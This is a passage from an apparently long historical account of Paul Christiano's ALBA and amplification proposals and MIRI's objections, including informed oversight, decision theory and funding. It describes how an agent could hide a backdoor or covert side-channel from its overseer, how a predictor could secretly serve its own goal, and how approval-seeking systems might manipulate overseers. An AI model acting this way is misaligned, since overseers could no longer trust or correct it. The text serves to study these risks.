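In the second round, A₂ tries this harder question and answers "salt". Hugh asks a copy of A₁ how to measure solubility, and it tells him to see how much of each substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. He asks other copies about salt and sugar, and they answer 360 and 2,000 grams per litre. Hugh concludes that sugar is about 5.6 times as soluble, so he gives A₂'s answer a low score. He would have given "sugar" a high one.

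A₂ trains only on the scores, so it doesn't have to ask Hugh's questions. With enough training, it can make such comparisons in one step. In a third round, Hugh could ask copies of A₂ to compare pairs of substances while he works on a question about twenty of them.

### Why a day-long review can be affordable

Christiano wrote that having a person direct every decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI systems become more capable (project summary in Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). ALBA looks even more expensive, because Hugh may spend a whole day judging something an agent did in a second.

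A day has 86,400 seconds, so reviewing every decision would take 86,400 times as long as making it. If Hugh reviews only one decision in 86,400, chosen at random, the average cost is

86,400 seconds ÷ 86,400 decisions = 1 second per decision

An agent that makes one decision a second would keep one reviewer busy around the clock. If a hundred copies of the agent share the same training data and the total number of reviews stays fixed, the average review time falls to a hundredth of a second per decision. Christiano made a similar point in *Human in counterfactual loop*, where one person oversees a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

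Training also keeps the work from multiplying with each round, because Hugh consults a trained agent that answers in a second without consulting anyone else.

Arbital's *ai control on cheap* explains how developers might also use a cheap score, such as how much money an agent earned. Call the cheap score *R* and the careful overseer's score *A*. The agent gets *R* in every trial. In a random fraction *ε* of trials, the overseer also reviews the decision, and the agent gets a correction of (*A* − *R*)/*ε*. The expected total is

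*R* + *ε* · (*A* − *R*)/*ε* = *A*

So on average the agent learns from the careful score *A*, although the overseer rarely gives one. For example, an action might get a quick score *R* of 0.9 when the overseer would give it 0.4. If the overseer reviews one trial in 100, each review of that action produces a correction of −50. Such large, rare corrections make learning noisy. The method therefore works best when *R* is close to *A*, or when a learned model can predict *A* well and replace *R*.

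Christiano hoped to reduce the extra cost of alignment almost to zero, though he thought society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or perhaps even twice as much. He also argued that even an aligned system only a tenth as efficient as an ordinary one would be valuable, because developers could use it as the overseer for training an efficient system.

The calculation covers only the reviewer's time, and random reviews can still miss rare disasters.

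### What the overseer may not know

Giving Hugh more time and more copies of an agent makes him smarter, but he may still not know why the agent he is judging acted as it did. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, and Taylor et al. listed it as one of eight research topics in MIRI's 2016 agenda.

Suppose an agent writes a program that works correctly except when it receives one 64-bit code, which the agent chose. An overseer who can't find the code by reading the program might have to try about 18 billion billion possibilities, which would take almost 600 years at a billion per second. Even an overseer much more capable than the agent could miss the flaw, because a flaw can be far easier to hide than to find.

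Yudkowsky later gave an example in which someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The overseer can easily run the program and check that it solves the puzzle, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. If the overseer can't detect the transmissions, a program that makes them gets the same score as one that doesn't, so training on that score does not favor the program that only solves the puzzle.

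Christiano proposed giving the overseer some insight into the agent's thinking. For example, the agent could share part of its neural network with a second system that explains what the agent is doing. This might let the overseer use information already in the network without rediscovering it. But the second system also needs training, and an overseer who scores its explanations may not know when they leave something out.

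Some correct judgements also have no obvious explanation. *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* compares justifying one to convincing a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. A machine could explain that it adjusted a model until it labelled many known pictures correctly, and that the new picture is similar to those. Another AI could then look for errors in this argument. This is a reasonable check on an ordinary image classifier, but it gives less evidence about a system that behaves differently when it recognises an unusual situation.

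### Does alignment survive every round?

The case for ALBA resembles a proof by induction. The first overseer is Hugh, who is trustworthy because he is on his own side. If a trustworthy overseer can train a less intelligent agent to be trustworthy, and Hugh and many copies of that agent form another trustworthy overseer, then the same argument applies to every later round.

The first step is the easiest to accept, although even Hugh can be careless. Training is harder to trust, because the overseer may lack information and sees only a sample of what the agent does. Amplification could also fail even if every copy means well, because Hugh might combine harmless answers into a harmful plan without noticing.

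Calling agents of different abilities "aligned" in the same sense is also a problem. A weak agent might pursue a description of human happiness that works in every situation it can bring about, but a more powerful successor could create situations nobody had considered, where the same description would lead it to do something terrible. Christiano mostly asked for something more modest, such as an agent that is benign and accepts correction. Such an agent doesn't need a complete description of human happiness, but the overseer still has to recognise an attempt to escape correction in an unfamiliar situation.

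Even small risks add up. If each round preserves alignment with a probability of 99%, and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 rounds succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

For a 99% chance that all 20 rounds succeed, each round would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The real chance could be better or worse. The rounds might succeed or fail together if they all depend on the same assumption, and later rounds might be safer if each successful round makes the overseers better at noticing problems.

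Amplification can also multiply mistakes within a round. If Hugh relies on ten answers from copies that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 10%. Taking the majority answer from three copies would cut the chance of a wrong answer to any one question from 1% to about 0.03% if their mistakes were independent, but copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. If A₁ has wrongly learned that a litre of water dissolves 3,600 grams of salt, asking it three times won't help, and Hugh will teach A₂ that salt is more soluble than sugar.

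Christiano responded that Hugh takes part in every amplification, so he can catch some errors before a new agent learns them, and that adversarial training looks for rare failures that ordinary reviews would miss. He also separated ordinary mistakes from malignant ones, as he did in his argument with Yudkowsky about mispredicting people. He expected the agents to "mess up all over the place", and wanted a system in which being much less intelligent wouldn't make them malicious.

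Christiano had also considered training many different predictors, perhaps a million, and comparing their answers. When they disagreed, a real person would show which was right, and developers would discard predictors that were deliberately wrong. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much. He suggested ways to represent a large collection of predictors with less computation, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic about the approach and more hopeful about verifying agents and understanding how they work internally.

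### Can people divide difficult thinking into small pieces?

Amplification assumes that many limited agents can solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. This is easy in the salt and sugar example, where each question has a short answer and Hugh understands how the answers fit together. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano considers a much harder case, in which people who have never encountered calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each person works for only one day, which may be too little time to understand the theory. If so, the group would have to write correct sentences about a theory that no member understands.

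He described several ways to organise the copies:

- A copy can read the question in advance and give the main agent a hint.
- The main agent can create assistants and ask them questions.
- The assistants can create their own assistants. They can also tell one another which agent to ask for more information, so a short message can refer to a large body of work.
- All the agents can share a large external memory and run programs on it.

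The last arrangement can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. This doesn't make it safe, because the agents could run a powerful program that none of them understands.

Christiano used the term "obstruction" for a limit that no amount of repeated amplification could overcome. In his example, a person's brain contains a random rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every string of bits. The only way to learn an answer is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. If the procedure lasts a day, nobody can ask about strings longer than 86,400 bits, and repeating the procedure doesn't help.

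Human values could be a similar obstacle if it takes more than a day to discover what someone really cares about. Christiano didn't think this would be a serious problem, because he already believed that a basic understanding of people was enough for an agent to avoid the worst outcomes while it learned more.

A commenter on *Capability amplification* thought the starting point mattered a lot. If an efficient method could improve any weak agent, developers could apply it repeatedly to a neural network with random weights and solve the whole problem. The method is more plausible if it starts with a person, who already has good judgement and considerable ability. Christiano thought amplification looked less tractable than his other research problems. He said it might already have good enough solutions, or might be the original alignment problem in another form.

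### Yudkowsky's 2018 critique

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a critique of ALBA and its successor, iterated distillation and amplification, which MIRI (2018) published on 19 May with replies from Christiano. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal, but said he could not find any concrete version in which all the parts worked together.

One objection was that a system made of good agents isn't necessarily good. Suppose many kind people follow instructions for moving symbols around, and together they run a computer program. None of them understands the program, so their kindness doesn't affect what it does. Even if they are allowed to depart from the instructions, they don't know when they should.

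Yudkowsky's example of a difficult task was inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses curvature without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. He imagined agents who start with arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then disappear. He couldn't see how such agents would invent the method unless they were unknowingly running a more intelligent program. They also couldn't judge whether that program was using the method for good or evil.

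Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that any system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, a system becomes dangerous when something inside it searches for ways to achieve the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't run such a search, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search, and said amplification works only if people can increase capability without that kind of search.

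This clarifies the dispute but doesn't resolve it. The agents have to notice when the procedure they are following has become a dangerous search, even if the procedure is too large for any of them to understand. Christiano thought the two sides disagreed about how well difficult thinking divides into parts, and suggested finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed. He wouldn't use the invention of Hessian-free optimisation as one of these tasks, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

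Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether Go programs were a useful comparison. Christiano had suggested AlphaGo as a model of amplification. A search improves on the move a network first proposes, and the network can learn to predict the result of the search, so the next search starts from better proposals. Yudkowsky replied that Go has an outside standard, since the rules determine who wins.

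He imagined a network without that outside standard, whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train another network to jump straight to the state the original reaches after 100 steps, and then let the new one run for longer. If the original would stop improving at some level however long it ran, its successors would stop there too. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time.

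Yudkowsky was more comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought could do nice things. But the training data would come from people who each had only a day, and as he understood the plan, the early agents would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. If their combined system instead learned to get high approval scores from them, he expected it to manipulate them.

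Yudkowsky thought the method wouldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He still found Christiano's work exciting and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted that these difficulties were legitimate, but thought most of them would also affect other approaches, including MIRI's. He didn't see why they should be as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

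### What ALBA needed from a learner

Christiano put ALBA's code in a public repository, but it doesn't solve the problem of building a capable learner. One line of code on his slides imports reinforcement learning from a module called "capabilities". He later said that an AI built from learning alone was the single most likely possibility, though still not particularly likely.

The algorithm would have to learn complicated behaviour from rare scores, work out which parts of its behaviour earned them, and apply what it learned to situations nobody had reviewed. For the question-answering version, it would also need to understand open-ended questions and give answers that help a person judge a more capable agent. Reliability is a separate requirement, because an agent with an excellent average score can still cause a disaster in a rare case.

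In 2016, developers could train a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure, which is the basic operation needed to make an amplified agent fast. They could therefore build a toy version of ALBA for a task such as arithmetic, with a program in place of Hugh. But no learner could serve as a general assistant on the questions that made oversight difficult.

Researchers could test amplification using people instead of a learner, and Christiano thought this was probably the most worthwhile kind of experiment at the time. A group of people who each work for an hour can stand in for copies of an agent. Researchers can give them a problem whose concepts are slightly too complicated for any one of them to understand in an hour, and see whether some way of organising them lets the group solve it. This would address the disagreement about dividing up difficult thinking, though people who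 already share years of education have a large advantage over the early agents in ALBA.

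## MIRI's doubts about trained predictors of people

All of Christiano's designs rely on a learner that anticipates what a person would do or approve of. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could safely build a good one without first understanding how planning works. Around the time of the ALBA proposal, Christiano discussed this doubt online with Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher and lead author of its 2016 machine-learning agenda. Each wrote out the argument as they understood it. Taylor was paraphrasing Soares and trying to make the best case for a view she hadn't fully accepted. Christiano accepted most of the argument but not MIRI's conclusion.

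### Why a predictor might need to plan

The argument has four steps:

1. People solve hard problems by planning. They choose what to do, and also what to think about next, by considering where it is likely to lead.
2. A system that predicts what someone will conclude after a lot of thought has to do some planning of its own.
3. If its builders don't understand planning, they can get this ability only by searching for whatever predicts well. They then have a planner inside the system and don't know how it works.
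4. A planner that nobody understands is dangerous, even if its builders only wanted predictions.

If this is right, trying to make AI safe by predicting people doesn't avoid the difficult part of the problem. Building the predictor could go disastrously wrong in as many ways as building any other advanced AI, and its builders would still need the theory of good decisions that MIRI was working on.

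Most of the discussion was about the second step. Taylor's version starts with the question of why a predictor of people would work at all. The predictor probably infers the person's goal and uses its own planning ability to find a way to achieve it, since learning the physics of the person's brain and simulating it would take far too much computation. Anyone relying on its predictions then has to know how well it plans.

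She gave the example of a complicated maths question that people answer by splitting it into parts. To predict someone's correct answer, the system probably has to split the question too. Suppose, for illustration, that the solution takes 12 steps and there are 10 things to try at each step. There are then 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. A system that narrows each step to two sensible options has only 2¹² = 4,096 sequences to try, but picking out those options is already a kind of planning.

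Another participant, who had had the same argument with Soares, asked why people should be different from anything else that machines learn to predict. The participant argued that a system can learn to forecast the weather without built-in knowledge of it, and that a rough model of how someone thinks predicts much of what they do. Taylor replied that a decent weather forecast needs only a little planning. For example, a network could decide which simulations are worth running, and training could reward it when a simulation made the forecast more accurate. She didn't expect anything so simple to predict someone doing original research for more than an hour. She considered two weeks of thought a clear case where it would fail, though a minute's thought might need only pattern recognition. Christiano mentioned a rule of thumb, which he thought came from the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever,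 that developers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

Taylor had also asked Soares whether learning to predict planners might be like learning to recognise objects, which networks already did well without anyone writing down the rules. On this account, recognising an object is easier because it doesn't take a long series of thoughts, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it. Mistakes about objects are also much less dangerous than plans with the wrong goal. The other participant pointed out that human brains are neural networks too, and people plan with them.

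This exchange narrowed the disagreement considerably. Taylor accepted that something like the Neural Turing Machine might learn to plan without anyone designing or understanding its planning. Her remaining claim was that builders need to understand planning to make the predictor safe.

### Predictors that are partly right

Taylor thought a very accurate predictor of people would be safe. She worried about a fairly accurate one, because it might be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out people's goals. It could predict people well throughout training and then occasionally produce a plan for the wrong goal.

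Suppose a system predicts what a garage owner would decide after thinking for two weeks about how to attract customers. It has learned that the owner wants more customers, but not that the owner cares about honesty. This usually makes no difference, because the honest plans are also the ones that work. But when fraud would work better, the system predicts a detailed and effective fraud. A weak planner with the same misunderstanding would have produced a fraud that failed. The pseudo-genie that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about could also guess wrongly about its user, but Taylor's predictor can turn a wrong guess into a plan that works.

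Her extreme case is a predictor that contains an agent with a goal of its own. This agent usually predicts correctly, but gives a wrong prediction whenever that would serve its goal. A test of average accuracy could easily miss such an agent, just as random reviews can miss rare disasters.

Rice's list of reasons to doubt that act-based agents would stay act-based includes a similar possibility, that goal-directed parts could arise inside the agent and eventually overpower the rest of it. Rice also quotes a critic who suspected that "modeling humans" just moves the unsolved problems into whatever does the modelling.

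Taylor saw internal approval-direction as an attempt to deal with this danger, by making the system's planning look more like planning that people understand.

Decision theory was also a concern, because a predictor might need the right theory to predict, say, someone writing a paper about decision theory. One answer was that every predictor with a bad decision theory has a similar counterpart with a better one, and the system will switch to the counterpart once some examples tell the two apart. This could require a lot of predictors. If they can differ in *N* yes-or-no ways, covering every combination takes 2ᴺ predictors, which is more than a billion when *N* is 30. A system that could notice and correct a predictable bias would have only 30 possible corrections to consider in that case. Another comment pointed out that a bad decision theory is a mild fault compared with a predictor that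 works against its users, so a design that can't cope with the first problem has no chance against the second.

### Christiano's three replies

Christiano thought many machine-learning researchers would agree with the substance of MIRI's argument, if not the wording. He didn't expect anyone to train a simple model that directly solves every problem a person can. He hoped instead to train a simple model to operate other computing machinery, as the Neural Turing Machine operates its memory, and he accepted that such a system would plan. But he thought the argument became weak when MIRI used it to decide what researchers should work on. He couldn't point to the exact flaw, because nobody could state the argument precisely. A later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, still describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise.

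He replied mainly with his 2014 argument against locking in decisions. A goal-directed AI may keep whatever decision theory and initial beliefs it starts with, while an agent that defers to people can end up with better ones. He considered this a central advantage of act-based agents and thought nobody had given a strong response to the argument.

The best response Christiano could think of was that a bad theory might cause a disaster before anyone corrects it. Several strange arguments had already surprised researchers, and there may be more to come. One holds that we may be living in a simulation, and another that a distant superintelligence could blackmail us. In a third, called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises such an enormous reward that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Christiano saw some merit in this response, but he treated such questions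 as a separate and less urgent problem because people could get them wrong with or without AI.

They aren't entirely separate, though. In Christiano's own example of an AI that reads a message about simulated copies, the AI's beliefs about whether it is a copy stop it from doing what its real user would want. The user can't rely on the AI's deference to correct those beliefs, because the beliefs determine whose answers the AI is trying to predict.

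Christiano also mentioned a different argument for studying planning, but didn't respond to it. If researchers understand only weak methods of planning, systems that use stronger methods nobody understands will outcompete the ones people can check.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky hadn't engaged with systems that learn how to think through reinforcement learning, which Christiano considered the most plausible way for deep learning to become a central part of powerful AI. He said Yudkowsky kept claiming that safety work on deep learning wouldn't carry over to extremely powerful systems, while avoiding the question of these learners. Even if the complaint was fair, it showed only that Yudkowsky hadn't made his case, and such learners might still be as dangerous as he feared.

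Christiano also replied that researchers should try to align existing reinforcement learners, which nobody knew how to do, before worrying about techniques that didn't exist. He argued that a problem is easier to work on with a concrete model, and that the work matters far more if powerful AI arrives soon, when it would probably use familiar techniques. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that future techniques would bring the biggest difficulties. On that view, aligning systems of the current kind is probably very hard or impossible, so trying is especially futile.

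These are an opponent's descriptions of Yudkowsky, but his own statements support part of them. In a later interview with Sam Harris, he said that current methods of getting an AI to do anything at all didn't seem to him to scale to general intelligence. That is close to the view Christiano attributed to him, though it doesn't show that he had ignored systems that learn to think. Not all of MIRI's researchers wanted to do without machine learning. According to another participant in these debates, by about 2018 Soares expected that any aligned general AI would probably combine ordinary machine learning with parts that look quite different.

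### Whose decision theory does the agent follow?

Christiano's reply about deference assumes that an agent seeking its overseer's approval will follow the overseer's decision theory. Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) tests this assumption mathematically and finds that whether it holds depends on what the overseer sees before giving a score.

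In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time.

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. It compares these expected amounts:

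One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

So it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory treats what is already in the box as fixed, like the opponent's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the opaque box is full with probability *p*, the comparison is:

One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. An evidential reasoner picks the action *a* with the highest E[U | *a*], and a causal reasoner picks the one with the highest E[U | do(*a*)]. The "do" means treating the action as if someone had set it from outside, so it is not evidence about the prediction.

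Oesterheld adds an overseer who scores the agent's choice by estimating how much utility it produced. This setup involves two decision theories, one that the overseer uses to calculate the score and one that the agent uses to seek a high score.

Suppose someone secretly invests the money in things the overseer values, so the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes. The overseer's decision theory then determines the agent's choice. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. The agent's choice directly causes its score, so even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

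An overseer who sees the money before scoring no longer needs to estimate anything and can use the amount as the score. The agent then faces the original problem again. It takes one box if it reasons evidentially and both if it reasons causally.

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the choice | Either | Evidential | One box |
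| Only the choice | Either | Causal | Both boxes |
| The money | Evidential | Either | One box |
| The money | Causal | Either | Both boxes |

The result still holds if the overseer knows things the agent doesn't. Before it acts, the agent can't expect this extra information, *K*, to push the overseer's estimate in any particular direction. For an evidential agent and overseer, for example,

E[ E[U | *a*, *K*] | *a* ] = E[U | *a*]

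Once an agent has taken both boxes, a causal overseer agrees that it probably got only $1,000, because the predictor is usually right. But if she scores it on that basis, she rewards taking one box, which she thinks is a mistake. She has to either give scores she knows are inaccurate or accept an agent that chooses wrongly by her standards.

Christiano had already claimed in 2014, without proving it, that the overseer's theory would prevail when the overseer looks only at the action. He also considered it crucial that the overseer does not observe the consequences. Oesterheld's result therefore supports Christiano's reply about deference when that condition holds. However, scores are less accurate when the overseer can't look at the results, and the agent may learn more slowly.

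It also conflicts with some of the ways Christiano hoped to make overseers better informed. For instance, Hugh could judge Arthur with the benefit of hindsight, but when the overseer knows how things turned out, the agent's own decision theory determines how it acts. Oesterheld concludes that if the overseer looks at both the action and the results, designers have to align the decision theories of both the overseer and the agent, which brings back some of the work that deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

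The proof covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. It assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows one of the two theories. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learners. He also notes that an agent following either theory would want to switch to a slightly different one. This complicates Christiano's picture of agents that keep the theory they start with, but an agent that changes its theory by its own standards needn't end up with the one people would choose.

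Versions of Newcomb's problem are easy to create for software, even though the problem looks artificial. Successful programs usually run as many copies, so one copy's choice is evidence about what the others will do. Oesterheld thought the two theories would probably agree in most situations, but that they might disagree more often with AI.

### Would people correct the mistakes?

Deference also requires people to find the right answers eventually. Wei Dai, who had debated Christiano on his blog, was more pessimistic about this than Christiano or MIRI. He argued that people's views tend to diverge when they have no experiments or proofs to check their ideas, as happens in politics and religion. He thought researchers knew almost nothing about how philosophical progress happens, so they couldn't assume that people overseeing AI systems would make any.

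Taylor asked him to consider an AI that keeps a group of people in a secure place with everything they need. The AI gains as much power as it can, and after 100 years it asks them what to do next. They can settle some questions and take another 100 years to think about the rest. This separates the problem of building an AI that defers to people from the problem of answering every philosophical question beforehand.

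Dai replied that other AIs would try to reach the group with manipulative messages, and that only one attack had to succeed. He added that competition might not allow 100 years of thought. If other AIs merged into more efficient systems, the deferential AI might have to join them on terms that nobody had worked out, or lose its influence. Christiano thought the group only had to keep becoming wiser without losing its values, which even one person thinking for a day could begin to do. He suggested that two AIs could merge by building a third to gain control of resources and later flip a coin to decide whose owners got to use them.

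Dai's objection to the coin shows how a decision that looks technical can give away something valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gets 99% of the resources and the loser 1%. Someone who values resources in proportion to their amount is as happy with this as with a guaranteed half. But if the benefit someone gets from resources grows with their logarithm, the coin flip is worth only as much as a guaranteed share of

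√(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. An AI that accepts the coin flip on this person's behalf gives up most of what a half share was worth. Christiano expected simple arrangements to capture most of the gains from bargaining, and thought people could work on bargaining separately from AI control.

### Messy and principled AI

Taylor later wrote a longer account of the disagreement that contrasted two kinds of AI. "Messy" AI comes from a search or a training process such as gradient descent, and "principled" AI is based on a theory of reasoning similar to probability theory. Christiano wanted to align the messy kind, and MIRI wanted to develop the principled kind. For MIRI's side, she combined the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and Soares's co-author Benya Fallenstein, and checked with Soares that she had captured some of his main reasons.

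She thought Christiano and MIRI agreed about the danger and accepted the general argument for why advanced agents would seek resources and deceive their operators. Both believed that a system found by random search would probably have values very different from ours. They also thought that the best-scoring option under almost any simple objective is strange and bad for people, and that patching one such failure usually leads to another.

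MIRI's case for principled AI starts from experience with confusing questions. Researchers can sometimes clear up a confusion by finding out what kind of thinking produces it. Taylor's example is Daniel Dennett's account of free will, which explains why people feel free. If researchers don't do this, they tend to isolate the confusion without resolving it. For example, they might train a network to predict which mathematical statements are true and still not know how anyone should reason about unproved mathematics.

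MIRI hoped to understand intelligence in general in the way people understand minimax, a method for playing games such as chess. A minimax program assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them, and works backwards from the possible endings. People can follow this reasoning and imagine doing it themselves, so they know why the program chooses a move. With a similar account of intelligence, researchers could build an AI whose reasons they understood. Without one, they need some other explanation of why the AI is aligned, and MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine what that would be.

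This matters more for tasks without quick feedback. Taylor called a task a "learning problem" if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. People can reason well about things they can't check, such as the state of a distant galaxy, so some rules of good reasoning seem to carry over from questions they can check. Developers might find such rules by searching for programs that do well on small tasks, but the search could also find a dangerous program.

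Her example is a search for a short program that reads data from the internet and produces an agent that does well on many tests. One short program simulates a universe with a terminal in it and waits for a civilisation to find the terminal. The civilisation reads the data, works out what is going on and submits an agent that passes the tests but later pursues the civilisation's goals. Christiano largely shared this concern and favoured theoretical work on such cases, though he would have done it differently from MIRI.

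Christiano argued for messy AI on the grounds that safety researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers and so are unlikely to invent better techniques than everyone else. An aligned system will therefore probably be competitive only if it uses whatever already works, so he wanted a way to turn any capable system into an aligned one. If gradient descent makes a system capable by finding weights that score well on a test of competence, researchers should try to use it to find weights that score well on both competence and alignment.

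He also suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. Earlier researchers had often tried to write down an ideal version of human thinking, which hadn't always produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested that machines usually do better when they learn their rules. An agent that follows people's short-term preferences might not need a finished decision theory, since people don't have one.

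Taylor found both sets of reasons at least somewhat compelling. She was fairly optimistic about Christiano's approach, and thought his work and MIRI's might fit together. MIRI could look for rules of reasoning that generalise well, even if they were far too slow to use, and something like ALBA could train a fast system to follow them. She worried mainly that aligning every kind of capable system might be much harder than finding one good design.

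### What would count against each side

Christiano thought most technical problems are either solvable or impossible for a reason people can find. One such reason applies to a system that learns from one set of examples and then has to handle clearly different cases. Many rules fit the examples equally well but disagree about the new cases, so the examples alone can't determine which rule to trust. He wanted to look for solutions to alignment and for obstacles of this kind at the same time. Taylor thought this partly explained why Christiano's research looked so optimistic, since he would aim for the most ambitious result until he found a reason it was impossible.

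In reply to Dai, he described that result more exactly. He wanted a recipe that takes the hardware, models and training algorithms from a given line of AI research and produces a harmless system that can compete with the original. The extra work should grow more slowly than the research. For example, if the extra hours were the square root of the original hours, a project of 1,000,000 hours would need another 1,000, or 0.1%, and a project 100 times as large would need another 10,000, or 0.01%.

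Christiano would be wrong about a line of research if someone showed that no such recipe could exist for it. He expected this to happen for some lines of research, and was already worried about translation systems that learn to predict how people rate translations and then search for the one with the highest predicted rating. He thought this might be an insurmountable obstacle, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. A convincing proof that no recipe could exist would still be useful, because it could persuade developers to treat that kind of research with care.

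Dai doubted that the answer would be so clear. He thought efficient aligned systems could almost certainly exist, so researchers were unlikely to prove them impossible. He thought it more likely that aligned systems would take more resources to design, maintain and secure, for many untidy reasons. Christiano agreed that there would be some overhead, but it might be 1,000% or 0.1%, and he hadn't seen a good argument for the larger figure. Taylor expected evidence within ten years even without a proof. If researchers kept making aligned versions of new algorithms, and each version was weaker because it left out another source of the original's power, that would be nearly equivalent to a proof.

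It is harder to say what would refute MIRI's position. If someone could soundly explain why a messy system is aligned without understanding how it reasons, that would undermine MIRI's main reason for insisting on principled designs. Taylor also proposed a smaller test, building toy models of agents with short-term preferences but no utility function. The results would support Christiano if these agents worked without raising the old questions about decision theory, but MIRI's caution would look justified if the questions came back as soon as someone made the models precise. Taylor expected Christiano to be right about this, but wouldn't have been too surprised if the models turned out too messy to formalise.

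Vadim Kosoy, another participant, thought the contrast between messy and principled AI was misleading, because either kind would need a mathematical definition of an aligned system and a proof that the algorithm fits it, or at least a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it. Christiano thought less formal reasoning could sometimes be enough to show that a system has no reason to turn on its users. By the end of the discussion, the dispute had largely shifted from the two kinds of AI to whether researchers should align the algorithms other people were already building or design their own.

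## Who read, funded and adopted the proposals by the end of 2016

Most people who argued with Christiano about his proposals did so on the same few websites. By the end of 2016 the proposals had also attracted a small grant and shaped parts of two research agendas, one from MIRI and one from a group of machine-learning researchers that included Christiano.

### Comments on the posts

In *recent ai safety work*, Christiano told LessWrong readers about his first posts. The thread has about six comments, one of them evidently his own, so at most about five other people took part.

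Most of the comments were encouraging. One reader thought developers could already predict approval with simple methods such as logistic regression, trained on examples of actions that people had approved or rejected, and that people would find such a tool useful long before anyone used it to guide an AI. Another comment suggested having the system invent thousands of situations, propose an action in each and ask people with good moral judgement what they thought. A third suggestion was that the agent check whether its actions are legal, since many imagined AI disasters involve breaking the law early on. Nobody in this thread asked whether the agent would manipulate its overseer, which was the main objection to the December 2014 post.

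That post had a longer discussion on LessWrong. Readers raised at least seven points, though one person may have made several of them. The points ranged from comparisons with decision theory and ethics to worries about manipulation. One reader liked that an overseer could make the agent behave like an oracle, which only answers questions.

These numbers are small, but they don't measure how many people read the posts. A count of LessWrong comments leaves out any comments on Medium, conversations in person, and arguments under other pages, such as the long exchange with Yudkowsky about genies. Counting people would understate the Arbital discussions in particular, because Yudkowsky alone wrote several long replies there.

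Arbital's list of posts has gaps too. Three of the six posts that MIRI's researchers cited in 2016 are missing from Christiano's index there.

### A $50,000 grant

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog through a grant programme it launched in 2015. Its page on Christiano's project, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists a recommended amount of $50,000. The grant was to fund research on a middle course between a system that needs a person for every decision and one that pursues a goal without oversight. In this middle course, the system's behaviour would depend on what a human operator would have done if involved.

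Christiano proposed to work on two problems. The system might make wrong predictions about the operator and cause harm, and the operator might be unable to judge decisions in areas too complex to reason about without help. His disputes with Yudkowsky about prediction and ALBA concerned the same problems.

The programme funded 37 projects. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes a plan to support teams for up to three years, with most of the research starting by September 2015. Many of the three-year projects cost around $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student. Christiano's whole grant was smaller than one year of funding for those projects, so it is evidence that reviewers thought the idea deserved some work, but not that anyone had invested heavily in it.

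The institute also described the work to general readers. In a September 2016 profile, Kumar gives the example of a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done this before and has low confidence in the decision, so it sends a record of it to a human evaluator. The evaluator asks the owner about it, and the phone learns when to interrupt. People therefore only need to review the decisions the system would learn most from.

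This works as long as the owner is a good judge of interruptions. If the phone can predict the consequences much better than its owner can, the owner's annoyance may be misleading. Christiano wanted evaluators to get help from a less capable system in that case, and told Kumar that eventually "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior." He worried that such machines might come to resemble a large organisation whose work no individual understands and whose goals people wouldn't like.

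### Wei Dai's scepticism

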